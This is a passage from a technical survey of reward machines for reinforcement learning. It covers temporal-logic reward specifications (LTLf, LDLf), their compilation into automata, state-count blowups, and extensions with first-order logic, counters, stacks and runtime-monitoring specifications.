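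A time limit removes the problem in principle. If every episode ends within N steps, there are only finitely many label histories, so a machine could have a separate state for each and express any reward function over them. However, the machine may be far too large to use, and it would have to grow with N.

### Specifying rewards in logic

Designers can describe the rewarded histories in a logic and have a program build the machine, instead of drawing it themselves.

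The best-known choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, where a trace is a finite sequence of labels. Its formulas combine events with "and", "or", "not" and two temporal operators. "Next φ" is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that. Two common abbreviations follow from these. "Eventually φ" stands for "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never becomes true. The task of making a bridge, for example, becomes

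eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually (iron and eventually factory).

Some formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. On an infinite trace, "always eventually φ" requires φ to recur forever, but on a finite trace it only requires φ to be true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi observe in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013).

LTLf is weaker than regular expressions. It can't express "an even number of visits to A", which a two-state machine handles easily. To see why, consider only traces in which the agent is at A on every step, and write Aⁿ for the trace of length n. For every LTLf formula there is a length beyond which the formula is either true of all these traces or false of all of them. The proof builds up the formula piece by piece:

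- A single event has the same truth value for every n, and combining settled formulas with "and", "or" and "not" gives another settled formula.
- "Next φ" is true of Aⁿ exactly when φ is true of Aⁿ⁻¹, so it settles one step later than φ.
- "φ until ψ" is true of Aⁿ if ψ is, or if φ is true of Aⁿ and "φ until ψ" is true of Aⁿ⁻¹. Take n large enough for φ and ψ to have settled. If ψ is true, the whole formula is true. If both are false, it is false. If only φ is true, the formula has the same value for n as for n − 1, so it never changes again.

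But "the number of visits is even" switches between true and false each time n grows by one, so no LTLf formula can express it.

LTLf can express exactly the star-free languages, which are those with a regular expression that may use "not" but doesn't use the repetition operator *. Cohen, Perrin and Pin (1993) describe how this equivalence follows from earlier theorems. They also describe an algebraic test, by which a regular language is star-free exactly when a certain algebraic structure computed from it contains no group with more than one element. In the two-state machine for even visits, one visit to A swaps the states and a second visit swaps them back, which gives a group with two elements, so LTLf can't express that task. The counter for three coffees only moves forward, so LTLf can express that one. According to *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi,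 2018), the past-tense temporal logic that Bacchus and colleagues used for rewards in the 1990s has the same power as LTLf, so it can't express the even-visits task either.

De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces, or LDLf, to fill this gap. It adds formulas of the form ⟨ρ⟩φ, where ρ is a regular expression. Such a formula is true at a step if some stretch of the trace starting there matches ρ, and φ is true where that stretch ends. A special formula, *end*, is true when no labels remain. The formula ⟨ρ⟩*end* is therefore true exactly when the whole remaining trace matches ρ, so LDLf can express every regular language. De Giacomo and Vardi also showed how to translate every LDLf formula back into a regular expression, so the two have equal power. An even number of visits to A becomes

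⟨((¬A)*; A; (¬A)*; A)*; (¬A)*⟩*end*

where ¬A matches any label without A. The expression reads visits in pairs, with any number of other steps between them.

LDLf formulas can also be shorter than LTLf formulas for properties that both logics can express. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a physician who should check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), repeat this any number of times, and upload the records (c) before starting again. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩*end*, while their LTLf version joins five conditions. Plain regular expressions are less convenient when a task combines several requirements, because they have no direct way to write "and" or "not". *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2025) replaces the regular expressions in LDLf formulas with automata.

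### From a formula to a machine

A formula is either true or false of a history, so the designer also has to assign it a reward. Camacho and colleagues write a reward specification as a list of pairs (r : φ). The agent receives r at every step where the history so far satisfies φ. If several formulas are true at once, it receives the sum of their rewards.

Because the formula is checked at every step and "eventually g" remains true once g has occurred, the agent is rewarded again at each later step. To reward only the first occurrence, a designer can use ⟨(¬g)*; g⟩*end*, one of a dozen reward patterns that Brafman and colleagues write in LDLf. Camacho and colleagues also prevent repeated rewards in their LTLf formula for coffee delivery. The formula requires that the agent never steps on a decoration and that it eventually gets coffee and then reaches the office. It also requires that, after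 the agent gets coffee, it is at the office only at the last step of the history. Without this third condition, the agent would be rewarded again after the delivery.

The coffee task also has a compact LDLf formula. Use four abbreviations for conditions on a label, each of which excludes decorations: c for coffee, n for no coffee, o for office and m for no office. The formula is

φ₀ = ⟨n*; c; m*; o⟩*end*.

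It describes a history with no coffee at first, then coffee, then no office, and finally the office. The translation reads one label at a time and works out what the rest of the history must still satisfy. Each remaining formula becomes a state. Four rules, simplified from the algorithm that Brafman and colleagues give, are enough here:

1. ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ is the same as ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ.
2. ⟨ρ*⟩φ is the same as "φ or ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ*⟩φ": either stop repeating or repeat once more.
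3. When p is a condition on one label, reading a label turns ⟨p⟩φ into φ if the label satisfies p, and into *false* if it doesn't.
4. Reading any label turns *end* into *false*, because the history should already have finished.

φ₁ stands for ⟨m*; o⟩*end*, the part of the task that remains after the agent has coffee. The first two rules turn φ₀ into "⟨c⟩φ₁ or ⟨n⟩φ₀". A label with coffee then leaves φ₁, a label without coffee leaves φ₀, and a decoration leaves *false* because it satisfies neither condition. Similarly, φ₁ becomes "⟨o⟩*end* or ⟨m⟩φ₁". The office leaves *end*, any other harmless label leaves φ₁, and a decoration leaves *false*.

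The resulting automaton has four states. Only *end* is accepting, because it is the only one that is true when no labels remain. To turn the automaton into a reward machine, give a reward of 1 to every transition that enters an accepting state and 0 to all others:

| Remaining formula | Label | Next formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | c | φ₁ | 0 |
| φ₀ | n | φ₀ | 0 |
| φ₀ | decoration | *false* | 0 |
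| φ₁ | o | *end* | 1 |
| φ₁ | m | φ₁ | 0 |
| φ₁ | decoration | *false* | 0 |
| *end* | any | *false* | 0 |
| *false* | any | *false* | 0 |

The automaton needs all four states because *end* means success and *false* means failure. In the reward machine, these two states belong to the same class, since nothing that happens after either one earns a reward, so they can merge into one terminal state t. Renaming φ₀ to u₀ and φ₁ to u₁ then gives the coffee machine from the first section.

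For other formulas, reading a label can leave several alternatives open, so a state of the final automaton has to record a set of possibilities, and in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. If the expression under a star can match without reading a label, rule 2 could repeat forever. To prevent this, the full algorithm marks the repeated copy and treats it as false until the automaton has read a label.

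LTLf needs no separate method, because De Giacomo and Vardi showed that a program can translate it into LDLf in time proportional to the formula's length. For example, "eventually φ" becomes ⟨true*⟩(φ and not *end*). Camacho and colleagues point out that the same approach works for any language that compiles into finite automata, including parts of Golog, a programming language for agents, and of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems.

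If a specification has several pairs (r : φ), Camacho and colleagues build an automaton for each formula and run them side by side, as in the proof above. Here several automata may accept at once, and the machine outputs the sum of their rewards. Automata with 3, 4 and 5 states give a machine with at most 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 states. Brafman and colleagues use the same construction for planning and prove that, if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined automaton is the smallest that tracks which formulas are true. A machine that only has to produce the right rewards can sometimes be smaller, as the merging of *end* and *false* shows.

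Brafman and colleagues also cover tasks in which the reward should depend only on the complete behaviour. They give the agent an extra action, stop, which ends the episode and sets a new event, done, to true. They replace each formula φ with "done and φ", so the agent receives its reward once, when it decides to stop.

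## How large does the machine have to be?

A reward that a finite machine can express may still need millions of states. As the previous section showed, two histories need different states exactly when some continuation earns different rewards after one than after the other. The counts below include the state in which the task is over.

### Counts, errands and chains

A machine that gives a reward only for the kth visit to A needs k + 1 states, one for each number of visits from 0 to k. If a machine tracks two independent counts, the numbers of states multiply. For example, if the office task gives a reward of 1 once the agent has at least two coffees and at least three letters, the machine must distinguish three coffee counts (0, 1, and 2 or more) and four letter counts (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more). This takes 3 × 4 = 12 states, plus the terminal state t.

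Errands that the agent can run in any order are more expensive. The machine for fetching coffee and mail in either order and then going to the office has five states:

| State | Collected so far | Still needed for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nothing | coffee and mail, then the office |
| u₁ | coffee | mail, then the office |
| u₂ | mail | coffee, then the office |
| u₃ | coffee and mail | the office |
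| t | task over | no further reward possible |

No two of these states can be merged. For example, the continuation {mail}{office} earns a reward of 1 starting from u₁ and 0 starting from u₂. With n errands, the machine needs one state for each subset of errands already done, plus t, which makes 2ⁿ + 1 states, or 1,025 for ten errands. If the designer fixed the order of the ten errands, 12 states would be enough, but the agent could no longer choose the shortest route.

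Chains of steps multiply in the same way as independent counts. The earlier ball-touching task with two chains, red then green and blue then cyan, took 3 × 3 = 9 states. Toro Icarte and colleagues also set a task with a third chain, magenta then yellow, which takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Another of their tasks involves the same six colours in two chains of three. The number of states depends on how much of the order the designer leaves open:

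| How the six touches are arranged | States |
|---|---|
| One chain of six | 7 |
| Two chains of three | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Three chains of two | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |
| Six separate touches in any order | 2⁶ = 64 |

Extra states lengthen the Q-table and can enlarge other tables too. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues cope with unreliable event detectors by tracking a probability for each machine state, using a table with |U| × |U| × 2^|P| entries. For the task with 27 states and six colours, that is 27 × 27 × 64 = 46,656 entries.

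### Rewards that arrive late

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at each step if the agent was at A exactly k steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. With k = 3, if the agent was at A three steps ago and one step ago but not two steps ago, the next three rewards will be 1, 0 and 1, whatever it does now. Each pattern of visits to A over the last k steps leads to different future rewards, so the machine needs a separate state for each. There are 2ᵏ patterns, so a delay of ten steps requires 1,024 states and a delay of twenty requires 1,048,576.

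A small change in the task's wording reduces the number of states the machine needs from 2ᵏ to k + 1. If the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal at most k steps after a request, only the most recent request matters. The machine needs one state for each possible time since that request, from 1 to k steps, and one more for when there has been no request in the last k steps.

### What compiling a formula can cost

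A short formula can require a large machine. Expressing the delay of k steps takes an LTLf formula whose length is proportional to k, but a machine with 2ᵏ states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

A machine state has to record every way the rest of the history could still satisfy the formula. Each way is a set of subformulas that the remaining steps must satisfy, and a formula with n subformulas has at most 2ⁿ such sets. A state is therefore a set of these sets, so the machine can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) states. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a bound of this form for a translation that builds only the states some history can reach.

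Some tasks need this many states. Suppose an agent sees a series of binary codes, each n digits long, one digit per step. A special marker then announces a final code, and the agent earns 1 if that code has appeared before. An LTLf formula can express the condition that some earlier code matches the final one in every position, and its length grows only with the square of n. But the machine's state must record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have appeared, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. Three-digit codes give 256 sets, and five-digit codes give more than four billion. Any two of these sets lead to different rewards for some final code, so each set needs its own state, and no compiler can avoid this.

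Formulas written for practical purposes usually need smaller automata than the worst case. Bansal, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications*, note that the smallest automata for many real-life specifications are rarely more than exponential in the length of the formula. They tested compilers on 454 formulas, of which 400 were random combinations of smaller formulas and the rest described counters and the game of Nim. Their best tool compiled 372 of them within one hour and 8 GB of memory each. The smallest automaton had at least 1,000 states for 137 formulas, at least 100,000 for 26, and at least 750,000 for two. They could not determine the smallest size for another 21.

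The method included combining automata in pairs and shrinking the result after each step. In most cases shrinking removed half to two thirds of the states, but for Nim it reduced the number by orders of magnitude. The product of the sizes of the separate automata can therefore be far larger than the number of states a combined task needs.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used 1,145 test specifications, each made of 2 to 50 formulas. Compiling the separate formulas exceeded the 300-second limit in only 30 cases. Both sets of tests come from program synthesis, which aims to construct a program that satisfies a formula, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect for rewards. A learner can also handle fewer states than a compiler can. On a floor with 100 cells and four actions, a machine with 1,000 states requires 400,000 Q-values.

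A designer can avoid the doubly exponential case by writing the formula in the past tense, as Bacchus and colleagues did in the 1990s. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, explain that such a formula always has an automaton of at most exponential size. The machine for the code task is so large that any past-tense formula for the task must be exponentially long. The guarantee also matters less in practice than in theory. Zhu and colleagues reversed LTLf formulas into the past tense and compiled both versions, and the automata for the reversed formulas were often about as large as those for the originals, or larger.

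### First-order reward machines

An ordinary reward machine needs a separate event for each object. If the task is to visit every yellow checkpoint, the designer has to list the yellow checkpoints and add a state for each subset of them. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) shortens the description with first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to all objects of a kind or to some object of that kind.

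In a first-order reward machine, or FORM, events are facts about particular objects, such as "the agent is at checkpoint 4, which is blue". The conditions on transitions can still name a single object, but they can also contain two kinds of quantified statement:

- "Some X is blue" is true if the latest label includes a blue checkpoint.
- "Every X is yellow" is true if the agent has visited each yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state.

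The second kind requires remembering earlier labels, so a FORM has a buffer as well as a state. Each new label goes into the buffer. If the buffer then satisfies the condition on a transition, the machine changes state and empties the buffer. The reward depends on the old and new states. In Ardon and colleagues' tasks, it is 1 for reaching the accepting state and 0 otherwise.

Their running example is to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. Checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow, and 4 and 5 are blue. The two versions of the machine have these transitions:

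| Machine | State | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | u₀ | checkpoint 0 | u₁ |
| Ordinary | u₀ | checkpoint 1 | u₂ |
| Ordinary | u₁ | checkpoint 1 | u₃ |
| Ordinary | u₂ | checkpoint 0 | u₃ |
| Ordinary | u₃ | checkpoint 4 or checkpoint 5 | u₄ |
| Ordinary | u₄ | goal | accepting state |
| First-order | v₀ | every yellow checkpoint | v₁ |
| First-order | v₁ | some blue checkpoint | v₂ |
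| First-order | v₂ | goal | accepting state |

The ordinary machine has six states and the FORM has four. With n yellow checkpoints, the ordinary machine needs 2ⁿ + 2 states, which is 66 for six checkpoints, while the FORM still needs only four. "Some" reduces the number of transitions, since one condition replaces a list of alternatives, and "every" reduces the number of states.

Ardon and colleagues tested whether a program can find the shorter machine more quickly from records of the agent's behaviour. The program searched for the smallest set of logical rules that explained which records had achieved the goal. The times below are for the final search, which found the correct machine:

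| Task | Ordinary machine | FORM |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal | no result within an hour | 12.8 s |

In the second task, both machines have the same number of states, and the times are almost equal. In the third, the ordinary machine has two more states and twice as many transitions. Extra states have a large effect on the time because the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states. For the first task, the search covers 20 ordered pairs of states for the ordinary machine and only 6 for the FORM, counting an unused rejecting state in both.

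The FORM for the first task also remains correct when the number of yellow checkpoints changes. Ardon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each machine state with two yellow checkpoints on the grid, then moved the machine and policies to grids with four and six. They retrained only the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints and kept the one for reaching the goal. These agents learned much faster than those trained from scratch. The transfer failed when a single policy covered all machine states.

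### A shorter description or a smaller state space?

A FORM does not reduce the number of situations that the agent has to distinguish. In v₀, the agent must know which yellow checkpoints it has visited to decide where to go next. Ardon and colleagues therefore add one bit to the agent's state for each yellow checkpoint. With two checkpoints, the possible values before the machine leaves v₀ are "neither", "only 0" and "only 1". These correspond to u₀, u₁ and u₂ in the ordinary machine, so a Q-table would need the same number of entries for either machine. A neural network may still benefit from the bits, because it can generalise from one combination to another.

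Keeping the machine in one state while the agent makes progress can even make learning harder. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, object that a FORM gives no guidance among unordered subtasks, because the machine stays in v₀ until the agent has completed all of them. However, in Ardon and colleagues' test with two yellow checkpoints, agents that had to find both the machine and a policy learned faster with FORMs. That result is weak evidence about tasks with many more checkpoints, where the agent would go much longer without a transition.

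Levina and colleagues' shorthand has the same problem. In their example, an agent has to carry boxes to a station one at a time. Their numeric reward machine uses a variable for the number of boxes left, so it has the same few states for any number of boxes. An agent cannot learn directly from this machine, because one state covers many stages of the task, so a program first expands it into an ordinary reward machine. The clock that De Giacomo and colleagues add to a reward machine also shortens the description but not the merged machine.

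The expansion can also produce more states than the task needs. Levina and colleagues' first translation kept separate states for different orders of fetching the boxes, even when the same work remained, and it ran out of memory with more than five boxes. A second version labels each state with the remaining boxes and merges duplicates. With eight boxes, this leaves 511 states: 255 in which the agent must fetch a box, 255 in which it must go to the station, and one final state.

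The number of reachable states in the product depends on the environment as well as the machine. If the environment state s already records which errands the agent has completed, each s can occur with only one machine state u, so the machine adds no states. If s is only the agent's position, nearly every machine state can occur in every cell.

Levina and colleagues reduce what the agent has to learn by sharing policies between machine states. Their coupled reward machine has one policy for each box and one for the station, whatever else remains to be done. On a grid with 100 cells and four moves, eight boxes then require 9 × 400 = 3,600 Q-values instead of 510 × 400 = 204,000. The machine itself is larger, with 1,279 states before the final one, because it splits each fetching state into one state for each remaining box. However, the agent stores only one extra number for each state, an estimate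 of the steps left, which it uses to choose the next box.

This sharing could lead to worse policies, because the best way to reach one target can depend on which comes next. An agent may need to slow down before touching one ball so that it can turn towards another. Levina and colleagues therefore adjust the reward for each subtask according to the length of the whole episode. With this adjustment, their agent learned an optimal policy for eight boxes. It was also the only one they tested that learned to move the simulated cheetah to four positions in any order. Without the adjustment, it ran to the leftmost position without slowing down and took a worse route overall. The agent started from the same place in every episode, so each policy had to work for only one best order. If the starting place varied, the same policy might have to work for several.

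## Which tasks need more memory than a finite machine has?

A machine that counts up to k needs a state for each number from 0 to k, so its size grows with k. A task that sets no limit on the count may need more states than any finite machine has.

### Parcels without a limit

Suppose a courier robot collects parcels at a depot, hands them over one at a time and returns to its base. The task ends when it returns, with a reward of 1 if it has delivered as many parcels as it collected and 0 if it still holds any. Visits to the base before the first collection have no effect, so the robot can't earn the reward by doing nothing. The events are parcel, delivery and base, and there is no limit on the number of parcels.

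In the history pⁱ, the robot has collected i parcels and done nothing else. If two such histories, pⁱ and pʲ with 1 ≤ i < j, are both followed by i deliveries and a visit to the base, this continuation earns 1 after pⁱ but 0 after pʲ, because in the second case the robot still holds j − i parcels. Two histories need different machine states whenever some continuation earns different rewards after them, so pⁱ and pʲ need different states. This is true of every pair among the infinitely many histories p¹, p², p³ and so on, so no finite set of states is enough.

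For example, a machine with 50 states must be in the same state after two of the 51 histories p¹ to p⁵¹, say p⁷ and p³⁰. If the robot then makes seven deliveries and returns to the base, the machine gives the same reward in both cases, although the robot has finished the job in one and still holds 23 parcels in the other.

The same argument applies to a reward of 1 at every step where the agent has collected equal numbers of coffees and letters. If the agent collects some coffees and then i letters, the final reward is 1 if it collected exactly i coffees and 0 otherwise.

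The proof also applies to general reward machines, because they too have finitely many states. But a finite machine can do the task if the environment state s records how many parcels the robot holds. The labelling function can then report the event "empty-handed", and the machine only has to check for it at the base. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses events of this kind to control an agent in the game Minecraft with finite automata. One of the events is that the agent holds a given number of some item, which the automaton can check without counting because the game keeps the count.

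### Returning by the same path

Varricchione and colleagues describe a task that needs much more memory. An agent must find a treasure in a maze, then return to the exit, where it started, by reversing its path. If it went right, right and up, it has to come back down, left and left. The events are the four directions, the treasure and the exit.

The machine needs a different state for each outward path, because the return that reverses one path does not reverse any other. There are 4ⁿ sequences of n moves. A limit of ten parcels requires about ten states, but outward paths of ten moves require 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The reverse-repetition task that Malegaonkar and colleagues studied requires as many states as these paths do.

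### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives the machine a fixed number of counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. A transition depends on the machine state, the label and whether each counter is zero. The transition determines the next state, a fixed amount to add to each counter, and the reward. As with reward machines, a general form outputs a reward function. The machine can directly test whether a counter is zero, but not whether it equals another number, such as 7.

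The courier's task needs one counter, for the number of parcels the robot holds:

| State | Label | Counter before | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | parcel | zero | +1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | parcel | any value | +1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | delivery | positive | −1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | base | zero | none | t | 1 |
| u₁ | base | positive | none | t | 0 |

All other labels leave the state and the counter unchanged and earn 0. The same five rows work for three parcels or three million.

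The reward is Markov once the agent sees its environment state s, the machine state u and the counter values c. The proof is the same as for the product state (s, u), with (u, c) in place of u. But the agent now has a separate situation to learn about for every counter value it can reach.

In another task, the agent collects all the mail in the office, makes one coffee for each letter and delivers everything. The amount of mail varies between episodes, and the agent fails if it makes the wrong number of coffees. Bester and colleagues use two counters and three non-terminal states, with one state for each stage. One way is to count the letters on counter m. Each coffee then subtracts 1 from m and adds 1 to counter c. When m reaches zero, the agent has made enough coffee, and c holds the number of deliveries to make.

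Bester and colleagues' main learning experiment used a grid with three marked cells, which showed A, C and D at the start. The agent had to visit A until it turned into B after N visits, then visit B and C once each, and finally visit D exactly N times. They trained agents with one counting automaton for all values of N and with a separate reward machine for each value. Across 40 runs, training with the counting automaton took fewer steps in the environment. This is partly due to the design of the comparison, since agents using reward machines had to learn a new policy for each N.

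### Adding a stack

Varricchione and colleagues propose pushdown reward machines, which have a stack instead of counters. A stack is a list of symbols that the machine can read and change only at one end, the top. Adding a symbol is called pushing, and removing one is called popping. Each transition depends on the machine state, the label and the top symbol. It gives a reward and a next state, and replaces the top symbol with a string of symbols, which may be empty. The machine can also make silent transitions, which change its state or stack without reading a label. It is deterministic, so it never has a choice between two transitions.

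In the maze, the machine pushes each direction on the way to the treasure. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top, which the machine then pops:

| Step | Move | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | right, right | 0 |
| 3 | up, to the treasure | up, right, right | 0 |
| 4 | down | right, right | 0 |
| 5 | left | right | 0 |
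| 6 | left, to the exit | empty | 1 |

If the agent moved left at step 4, with "up" on top, it would fail.

Varricchione and colleagues also describe the successful histories with a grammar. Write u, d, l and r for the directions, t for the treasure and x for the exit. A successful history is P followed by x, where P can be replaced by any of

u P d, d P u, l P r, r P l, or t.

The run above comes from replacing P four times: r P l, then r r P l l, then r r u P d l l, then r r u t d l l. The grammar is context-free, meaning that a rule for P applies regardless of the symbols around P. Pushdown reward machines can express rewards whose histories form deterministic context-free languages, the languages that a stack machine can recognise without guessing.

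Here the treasure marks the point where the agent turns back, so the machine doesn't have to guess it. If the agent instead earned 1 whenever its whole path so far was a route followed by its reverse, a context-free grammar could still describe the rewarded paths, but a deterministic pushdown machine would have no signal for when to stop pushing and start popping.

A stack also handles nested tasks. In a longer version of the maze, the agent first walks to a safe location. It then makes several trips from there to find treasures, retracing its path after each one, and finally retraces its original path to the exit. The original path stays at the bottom of the stack while the machine pushes and pops the later ones above it.

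### Comparing counters and stacks

A stack can simulate one counter. The machine keeps a marker at the bottom of the stack and pushes the same symbol once for each unit, so the counter is zero when the marker is on top.

One counter cannot replace a stack. Suppose a machine has 10 states and a counter that changes by at most 1 per step. After ten moves, the counter has one of 11 values, so there are at most 110 combinations of state and counter value. But the maze requires the machine to distinguish more than a million paths. Silent transitions don't remove this limit, by a 1966 theorem that Varricchione and colleagues cite.

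Two counters can simulate a stack, but slowly. The machine encodes the four directions as the digits 1 to 4 and stores the stack as a base-5 number in one counter. To push a direction, it multiplies the number by 5 and adds the new digit. To pop one, it divides by 5, and the remainder is the digit it removes. Counters can only add fixed amounts, so the machine multiplies by emptying one counter a unit at a time and adding 5 to the other for each unit. Each of these steps is a silent transition, and pushing the tenth direction can take almost two million of them.

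A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Two stacks can represent the tape on either side of its current position, and two counters can encode both stacks. A machine with two counters and unlimited silent transitions can therefore run any algorithm. Bester and colleagues conclude that their automata cover every language a Turing machine can recognise. Bester's later thesis, also called *Counting Reward Automata* (2024), claims only that they cover the decidable languages, those for which some algorithm always halts with a yes or a no. This is the safer claim, because a machine that computes forever never outputs the reward for the step.

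| Memory | A task it can express | A task it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states only | up to ten parcels | parcels without a limit |
| One counter | parcels without a limit | returning by the same path |
| One stack | returning by the same path | equal numbers of letters, coffees and deliveries |
| Two counters, unlimited silent transitions | any reward an algorithm can compute | rewards that no algorithm can compute |

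The order changes without silent transitions, when the machine makes only one transition per step. Neither two counters nor a stack can then replace the other. Two counters can reach only about n² combinations of values in n steps, which is too few for the maze. They can still express the task with letters, coffees and deliveries, but a stack cannot, because it has to pop the record of the letters to check the number of coffees, which leaves nothing to compare with the deliveries.

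### How much of the stack should the agent see?

The agent's policy can depend on the environment state, the machine state and the whole stack. Varricchione and colleagues call this a full policy. A top-k policy can use only the top k symbols of the stack.

The difference in size can be enormous. Let g be the number of stack symbols and h the greatest height the stack can reach. If g is at least 2, the number of possible stacks is

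1 + g + g² + … + gʰ = (gʰ⁺¹ − 1) / (g − 1).

The stack's height is at most n·m·(e + 1), where n is the number of steps in the episode, m is the most symbols one transition can add, and e is the largest number of silent transitions that push symbols between two labels. The maze has g = 4 stack symbols, with m = 1 and e = 0, so the height is at most the number of moves. After up to ten outward moves, there are (4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101 possible stacks. However long the episode is, a policy given the top two symbols distinguishes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 cases, and one given only the top symbol distinguishes 5.

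When the stack uses only one symbol, as in the courier's task, only its height matters, so a full policy has h + 1 cases. Counters do not avoid the exponential growth in the maze. However many there are, they must have a different combination of values for each path, or the machine could not check the return.

Seeing the top symbol is enough in the maze. On the way out, the best move depends on the agent's location, and on the way back it is the opposite of the top symbol. For other tasks, Varricchione and colleagues propose a test that solves the full problem by value iteration, a standard planning method, and then compares all situations with the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols. If these situations always have the same value and the same optimal actions, some policy that sees only the top k symbols is as good as the best policy that sees the whole stack.

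The test is stricter than necessary. Suppose the agent is at the treasure with "up" on top of the stack, after a path of either three or seven moves. Its best action is "down" in both cases, but with a discount factor below 1 the longer return has a lower value. The maze therefore fails the test for k = 1, although the top symbol is enough to choose the best action. Checking that matching situations share at least one optimal action would be enough. Either check requires a model of the environment and a solution to the full problem, with a limit on the stack's height to keep the problem finite, so neither helps a designer who wants to avoid solving the full problem.

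When lower symbols do matter, an agent that can't see them gets less reward. In one small task, the stack starts with one to five paint symbols, one for each stain, and the agent does best if it asks for exactly that many units of soap. An agent that sees only the top two symbols cannot distinguish two stains from five. Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents, each seeing a different number of symbols, from one to five. The more symbols an agent saw, the better it did, and only the one that saw all five learned the optimal policy.

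With limited training, a smaller policy can still win. In the maze experiments, all agents used Q-learning or a version of it:

| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol only | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, full policy | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, with counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

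Counterfactual updates reuse each step to learn about other counter values, of which there were exponentially many here. The experiment also had a limit on real time, which the counter machines probably reached while encoding the path, so their failures reflect slow computation as well as slow learning. On the grid task with A, B and C, where one counter is enough, the counting agent with counterfactual updates did about as well as the stack agent that saw only the top symbol.

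### Specifications with variables

Donnelly and colleagues start from the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) instead of an automaton. Engineers use RML to check the behaviour of running software. An RML specification combines event patterns with operators such as sequence, choice, repetition and if-else. The patterns can contain variables. For example, "move north by y" matches a northward move of any distance and stores the distance in y, and a later part of the specification can require a move south by the same y.

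The monitor works like the translation from logic to automata described earlier. After each event, it rewrites the specification into what must still happen, and this remaining specification is the machine's state. It also outputs one of four verdicts on the specification: permanently true, permanently false, true for now, or false for now. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict and can add a reward for progress whenever the remaining specification changes.

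Suppose the courier has to collect all its parcels before it delivers any. Adapted from an example by Donnelly and colleagues, the specification starts with collect⟨1⟩ and has two rules:

- collect⟨n⟩ reads a parcel and continues with either collect⟨n + 1⟩ or deliver⟨n − 1⟩.
- deliver⟨n⟩ reads a delivery and continues with deliver⟨n − 1⟩ if n is above 0. If n is 0, it finishes.

With two parcels, the remaining specification changes as follows:

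| Event | What must still happen |
|---|---|
| none yet | collect⟨1⟩ |
| parcel | collect⟨2⟩ or deliver⟨0⟩ |
| parcel | collect⟨3⟩ or deliver⟨1⟩ |
| delivery | deliver⟨0⟩ |
| delivery | nothing |

Because n has no upper limit, the machine has infinitely many possible states. RML can express everything a regular expression can, as well as tasks like this one, but Donnelly and colleagues do not establish its exact expressive power. They note that tabular learning loses its guarantee when the set of states is infinite, so their experiments use tasks with finitely many states.

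In one experiment, the agent saw a number N from 1 to 10 in one cell and later had to visit another cell N times. The RML agent learned the task for every N. Agents with counting automata learned it only for N up to 3, because Donnelly and colleagues had built those automata for three values. Since a transition can add any fixed amount to a counter, seven more events and transitions would have covered N from 4 to 10. RML's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list the numbers in advance. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counting agent with ordinary Q-learning but slower than one with counterfactual updates.

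Donnelly and colleagues also argue that counting automata need a separate branch for each value in some conditional tasks. In their example, the agent visits A some number of times and then B. It must then go to C if it visited A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. They reason that the automaton cannot compare its count with M because a counter can be tested only for zero. But an automaton that counts down needs only one counter and the same few states for every M. It adds M − 1 to the counter on the first visit to A and subtracts 1 on each later visit until the counter reaches zero. When the agent reaches B, it must go to D if the counter is zero and to C if the counter is positive.

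### Does a time limit make every task regular?

Real episodes end, and a finite machine can in principle express any reward on label histories of limited length. Chen and colleagues use a version of this reasoning to argue that subtasks of bounded length with finitely many milestones are regular, although unbounded counting would need counters or a stack.

The argument is correct, so any practical case for extra memory must rest on the machine's size and how widely a designer can reuse it. If the courier can hold at most N parcels, a reward machine can use N + 3 states: one for each number from 0 to N, one for the time before the first collection, and t. The proof above shows that any reward machine for this task needs at least N states.

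| Most parcels held | States in the reward machine | States in the counting automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3, plus a counter |
| 10 | 13 | 3, plus a counter |
| 1,000 | 1,003 | 3, plus a counter |
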